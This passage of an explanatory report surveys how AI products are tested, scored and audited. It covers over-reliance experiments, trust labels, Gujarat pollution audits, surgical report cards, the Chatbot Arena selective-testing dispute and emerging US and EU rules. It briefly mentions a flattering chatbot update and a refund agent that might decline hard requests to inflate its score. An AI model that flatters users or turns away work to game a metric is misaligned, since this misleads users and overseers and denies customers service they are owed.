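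An explanation can also raise accuracy without helping people tell when the AI is wrong. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time alone and an AI is right 75% of the time. If an explanation leads that person to follow the AI in every case instead of a random half, their accuracy rises from 67.5% to 75%.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed.

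People followed the advice more when they saw the assessments agree, even though agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Seeing the assessments disagree had no effect on how much they followed it. Written explanations improved accuracy, but they also increased reliance on both right and wrong advice. The participants' response to agreement was reasonable, since independent sources that agree are usually more likely to be right, but it would be a mistake for any product whose two assessments share the same faults.

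Some kinds of support do help people find errors. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Source citations reduced over-reliance, as did visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for checking AI-generated answers against a document. People who saw relevant passages could check the answer themselves, and they worked faster than those with the full document and about as accurately. People who saw a language model's account of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

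### Trust from presentation and familiarity

People can trust a product more because its answers look better, even if it is no more reliable. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares several ways of marking how factual a chatbot's answers are. Before participants learned which answers were correct, confidence labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Participants also rated correct answers only slightly higher than incorrect ones for containing enough information (3.44 versus 3.37). Once they were told which answers were correct, which doesn't happen in ordinary use, correctness mattered most and the effects of the markings largely disappeared.

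Features that help people judge an AI system's answers can also mislead them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when the sources give weak support. Sun (2026) similarly warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation may be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

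Familiarity may work in the same way. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, reports that frequent users rated ChatGPT as more expert, predictable and transparent than other students. Students who found it easy to use also tended to see it as less risky, although ease of use is not evidence that the answers are right. The product's reputation did not significantly predict trust.

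Frequent users might trust ChatGPT because they have seen it work, or use it often because they already trusted it. They may also have easier assignments, on which ChatGPT makes fewer mistakes. A single survey can't separate these explanations, and students don't represent the general public well.

Repeated surveys of the public or of software developers could show whether trust and use rise together, but the results would be hard to interpret. Suppose 50 users rate their trust in a product at 8 out of 10, and 50 sceptics who rate theirs at 4 start using it because their employers require it. Use doubles and average trust among users falls from 8 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind. These surveys also can't show that better evaluation caused a change in trust, because models, prices and news coverage change between surveys along with the tests.

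### Reliance outside the tested conditions

A single score or label could lead people to rely on a product for tasks that nobody tested. The Digital Trust Label, for example, has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Its reliability criteria include keeping the service running, which is different from giving correct answers.

Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that the label included no accuracy measures, and worried that this could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 understood the criterion "fair user interaction" as its designers intended. In the survey, 81% of participants preferred an AI system with the label, but only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns. The certificate also lasts three years, with two audits in that time, while the software around a model can change weekly.

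These findings make over-extension plausible but don't demonstrate it, because no participant used a certified system for an untested task. To test it directly, researchers could certify a system for one kind of work, such as refunds to cards, and then measure how often people accept its wrong advice on another, such as gift cards. They could also test whether people accept less of that advice when the label names the excluded tasks.

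### Should users have to read test results?

On one view, people can't sensibly rely on a product without seeing how it performed. *Where is this coming from?* (Balloli, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with focus groups about an AI tool for questions on pregnancy and birth. The 24 participants were pregnant women and new parents, clinicians, and other health workers such as doulas. They disagreed about which sources were credible, but wanted to be able to inspect how the tool worked and to get help when it failed. The paper concludes that trustworthiness must be "inspectable and not asserted". Some patients in this field have good historical reasons to mistrust institutions, so an official seal may not reassure them.

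The opposing view is that most people reasonably rely on institutions and their own experience. Airline passengers don't read certification reports, and someone who uses a dozen AI products has no time to study a dozen evaluations. Wischnewski and colleagues' finding that a seal worked when people trusted its issuer fits this view. Users also don't all need to inspect a product themselves if journalists, researchers or patient groups can do it and publish what they find.

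Experience with a product is a good guide to its common and visible failures, but not to rare or hidden ones. If users can't recognise a wrong answer, more use won't help them judge the product. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that people struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it.

In the experiments, comparable scores helped people choose a product, so detailed test results are probably most useful to those who choose on behalf of others, such as the shop buying a refund agent. The experiments also suggest that someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer needs evidence about that answer, such as a relevant passage or a well-calibrated confidence score.

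### The missing field trials

None of these experiments varied how well a real product was evaluated while keeping the product fixed and following people who used it for their own purposes. The simulated market comes close, but its buyers had nothing to lose outside the experiment. Evidence from other industries involves real customers but doesn't keep the product fixed. For example, Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades drew customers to cleaner restaurants, but the grades also led restaurants to improve.

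A company could run such a trial by randomly assigning customers to see no test results, an overall score, or a detailed account of where its product fails. It would then audit a sample of answers and compare how often each group accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. It would need about 350 wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30% in the share that customers accept. If 3% of the product's answers are wrong, the company would have to audit about 11,800 answers per group, and more if many come from the same customers.

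Laboratory studies avoid this expense by using a high error rate, such as 50% for the medical questions and 25% for the car prices. Participants who see a mistake every few minutes have a reason to stay alert. Customers may check less when a product is nearly always right, so laboratory results could underestimate how often customers would accept a wrong answer.

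## Does it matter who runs the tests?

Test results can guide buyers only if buyers believe them. A developer that tests its own product has a reason to make it look good, and buyers know this. An outside tester may be more credible, but that depends on who chooses the tester, who pays and which results become public.

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show that good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose half of the refund agents on sale are good. A good agent is worth £10,000 a year to a shop and costs its developer £6,500 to supply. A bad one is worth £2,000 and costs £1,500. A shop that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £6,000. This is less than a good agent costs to supply, so developers stop selling them. Once shops realise this, they will pay no more than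 £2,000.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that AI buyers discount every company's claims equally, so a company that pays for safety teams and thorough testing can't charge more for its product. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and records opinions, but its results fit the argument.

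A credible test can restore the reward for quality. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, and shops pay the average value of agents with each result, which is £9,200 for a pass and £2,800 for a fail. A good agent then earns £8,560 on average, which covers its cost, and a bad one earns £3,440. The £5,120 difference is more than the £5,000 it costs to make a bad agent good, so a developer has a reason to do it.

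If the test is right with probability *a* and half of the agents are good, the extra income from being good is

(2*a* − 1)² × difference in value

With a test that is right 60% of the time, the reward is only £320, a sixteenth of the reward from the 90% test. A good agent would earn £6,160 on average, less than it costs to supply. A weak test may therefore barely change developers' incentives, even if it is run honestly.

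Selective disclosure can make a strong test weak. If buyers know that a developer took one test and published nothing, they can suspect a bad result. They can't draw that conclusion if they don't know how many tests the developer took. Suppose every developer takes the 90% test five times in private and publishes only its best result. An agent with a published pass then has about a 71% chance of being good instead of 90%. The loss is the same when a company keeps retesting products that fail.

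Honest disclosure can also put a company at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that documenting a product's weaknesses gives material to regulators, competitors and people who might sue. A company that says little avoids these risks.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required many polluting factories to hire outside auditors. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. The trial covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a package of four changes:

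- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was probably too little to pay for all the required measurements.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

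The old system produced very unreliable reports. Auditors reported about 85% of readings within the legal limits, but repeat measurements showed only 56%. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, but repeat measurements showed only 41%. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' particle readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the repeat measurements.

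The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from better firms joining the trial.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. But the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and a few extreme readings strongly influence the average. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

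The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries.

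The random rechecks would be fairly easy to adopt for AI testing. A developer could run most of the tests, since it has the best access to the product, and an independent team could repeat a random 20% of them without saying in advance which ones. If the developer falsified ten results, the team would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those tests. This works best for results someone else can reproduce, such as whether the right refund reached the right account.

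### Report cards for heart surgery

Even an independent tester can create bad incentives by scoring the wrong group of cases. In December 1990, New York began publishing death rates for each hospital's heart-bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards in November 1992. Hospitals could not choose the publisher or hide a bad score.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared changes in these two states with changes in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994. It used records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, covering almost a million bypass patients and 1.8 million heart-attack patients. The heart-attack patients were important to the design because surgeons can decline to perform a bypass, but hospitals have much less control over who arrives with a heart attack.

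| Outcome | Estimated effect of report cards |
|---|---|
| Bypass patients' hospital spending in the year before surgery, a measure of illness | Down 4% to 5% |
| Deaths within a year among bypass patients | Down about 1 percentage point |
| Heart-failure readmissions among sicker heart-attack patients | Up about 2 percentage points |

Hospitals were operating on healthier people, while sicker heart-attack patients were doing worse. Anyone who looked only at bypass patients would have concluded that care had improved. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Adjusting the scores for illness doesn't fully solve this problem, because a surgeon can see risks that the database doesn't record.

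The report cards also led more of the severely ill heart-attack patients to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that, overall, the report cards reduced patients' welfare in their first few years. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so it assumes that, without report cards, the two states would have followed the same trends as the others. The evidence on deaths among sicker patients was mixed, and hospitals might have improved over a longer period.

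Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on everyone with an illness, not only those who have an operation. The same change would help with AI. If a public score gives the share of attempted refunds that an agent gets right, a developer can raise it by having the agent decline difficult requests. A score that covers every customer who asks for a refund, including those the agent sends to staff, would show the downside of turning those requests away.

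### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user writes a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The Arena score summarises the votes. On its usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A) / 400))

where *s* is each model's score. A 50-point lead therefore means winning about 57% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

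In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies could test several unreleased versions on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories.

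Publishing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates quality, but the two sides disagree about how much. The size of the effect in Singh and colleagues' simulation is unclear, since one passage reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions and another about 100 points from 10. They also submitted two identical copies of a model to the live site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

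Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the variance in the simulation arbitrarily. It put the boost at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said it fades as new votes arrive. It also noted that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap.

A rough calculation supports Arena about the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 identical versions would then be about 14 points too high on average, a small advantage that further voting should remove. With fewer votes the advantage is larger, and 17 points were enough to move a model past four competitors.

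But private versions usually differ, and a company can pick the one voters like best. In Singh and colleagues' second experiment, two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Arena considers such selection useful because it helps companies find their best models. That is true if voters reward what users need, but users liked the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

Customers benefit from the selection only if they get the version that won. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators added the publicly released version and changed their policy. More votes would have made the customised version's score more precise, but would not have shown how well the version that buyers could download performed.

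The two sides also dispute whether access was fair. Arena says its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, and that any developer can submit as many versions as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues call the practice undisclosed and say only some companies knew about it. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, although Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

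Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Arena promised weaker changes. It would state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes would help correct for luck in the score, but buyers still wouldn't see how the other versions did.

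Arena also depends on the industry for money. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million eight months after it launched a paid evaluation service for AI developers and other businesses. Like the auditors under Gujarat's old system, Arena has a commercial reason to keep the companies it evaluates happy. This doesn't show that anyone has biased the rankings, which still come from users' votes.

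Evaluators who keep their questions secret prevent models from training on them, but also stop outsiders from checking the questions and the grading. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluation" both for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena and for those whose operators write the tests privately, because each hides part of the process. Random rechecks by a second organisation could provide some assurance without making the questions public.

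### A certificate based on results in use

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify AI systems based on what happens when people use them. They distinguish responsible AI, meaning good practices inside a company, from trustworthy AI, meaning good results that outsiders can verify. They argue that current assurance mostly examines models and their outputs, through measures such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, and gives much less evidence about the effects on people and organisations over time.

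Car buyers rely on safety standards, tests of the finished car and records of what goes wrong on the road, rather than on a dealer's account of how carefully the factory works. The proposed certificate for AI would similarly combine a minimum standard of company governance with independently verified evidence of benefit, in a form that buyers can compare. In high-stakes settings, the evidence would have to show that a system is beneficial as well as that it avoids harm.

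An outcome-based assessment of a refund agent might compare customers who used the agent with customers who dealt with staff. It would record whether they got the right amount, how long they waited and whether they had to complain. It could catch failures that a test of the model misses, such as a correct refund that the payment system never sends.

The proposal is persuasive about what to measure, but companies might still be able to manipulate the results. An independent body published the surgical report cards, which also measured real outcomes, yet hospitals could improve their scores by choosing easier patients. A certificate based on results would therefore need to record whom a product turned away. A product's results would also depend on the customer, since the same agent might work well in a shop with clear rules and badly in one without them. Certifying each combination of product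 and customer separately would multiply the work.

### Objections to outside testing

#### Dependence on the developer

An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a stake in the answer. In Gujarat, the problem was addressed by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking their work. No comparable safeguards would automatically apply if AI companies hired auditors of their choice.

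#### Limited access

An outside tester may know far less than the developer about how people use the product. In OpenAI's study of forecasts from past conversations, predictions from public data were less accurate than those from recent private data. An auditor who tests only through the public interface can't check how often failures reach customers. Giving auditors private records would help, but the company would have to protect its customers' privacy.

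Internal teams have an advantage because they can test a weekly update before anyone else sees it, but companies can cut those teams when priorities change. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society division.

#### Standards that lag the products

An auditor needs a standard to judge a system against. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that auditing tools still tend to cover separate stages of a system's life instead of the whole, more than five years after researchers identified the problem. A standard written for chatbots may not cover an agent that sends money. Broader standards avoid this gap but give the auditor more room to interpret them in the client's favour.

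#### Cost

An auditor must check about 3,000 refunds without finding an error to support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours. A developer with 1,000 customers can easily spread the cost of this work across them, but a new company with five customers may have to go without the certificate, even if its product is better.

#### Certificates that outlive the product

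A certificate describes the version that the auditor tested. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that each model update can change reliability in ways that accuracy scores don't show, and recommends retesting at regular intervals. The instruction that made Claude Code worse at coding was in place for four days, so even a monthly audit could have missed it. A certifier could require the company to rerun an agreed set of tests after every change, and could then recheck a random sample of the results itself. The certificate would then depend partly on the company's own testing.

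### The White House Accord

In the United States, the main new commitment to outside auditing is voluntary. Six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the White House published in December:

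| Date | What each company agreed to do by then |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying |

The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but not for completing the audits. The hiring deadline falls a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

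### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers more of a product's life. It already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risk, to evaluate those models, including with deliberate attacks, and to report serious incidents.

The Act also sets rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Developers must test these systems before sale, monitor them afterwards under Article 72 and report serious incidents under Article 73. Companies that use the systems must also monitor them under Article 26. Developers may assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

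Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing in July 2026, say the monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems would begin to apply in August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Under the proposal, the delayed rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The August 2026 date may therefore no longer hold.

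### A duty to test and a duty to perform

A company can meet a duty to test even if its product does badly, while a duty to perform requires the product to reach a set level. Gujarat's plants had both duties, since they had to submit audits and keep airborne particles below 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Aviation has both too. The Princeton researchers note that before aircraft systems enter service, they must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be.

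The dated commitments under the White House Accord require people, plans and standards, but they set no maximum failure rate. The EU Act goes further and requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It gives no number, which is understandable in a law that covers everything from exam marking to border control, so developers, standards bodies and regulators must decide what counts as appropriate.

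A testing requirement can still improve products if regulators order changes, buyers go elsewhere or a company's board refuses a release. Setting a performance level makes it clearer when these groups should act, but it also gives companies a precise target to game. Gujarat's limit was clear and backed by penalties, yet under the old system most auditors' particle readings fell just below it.
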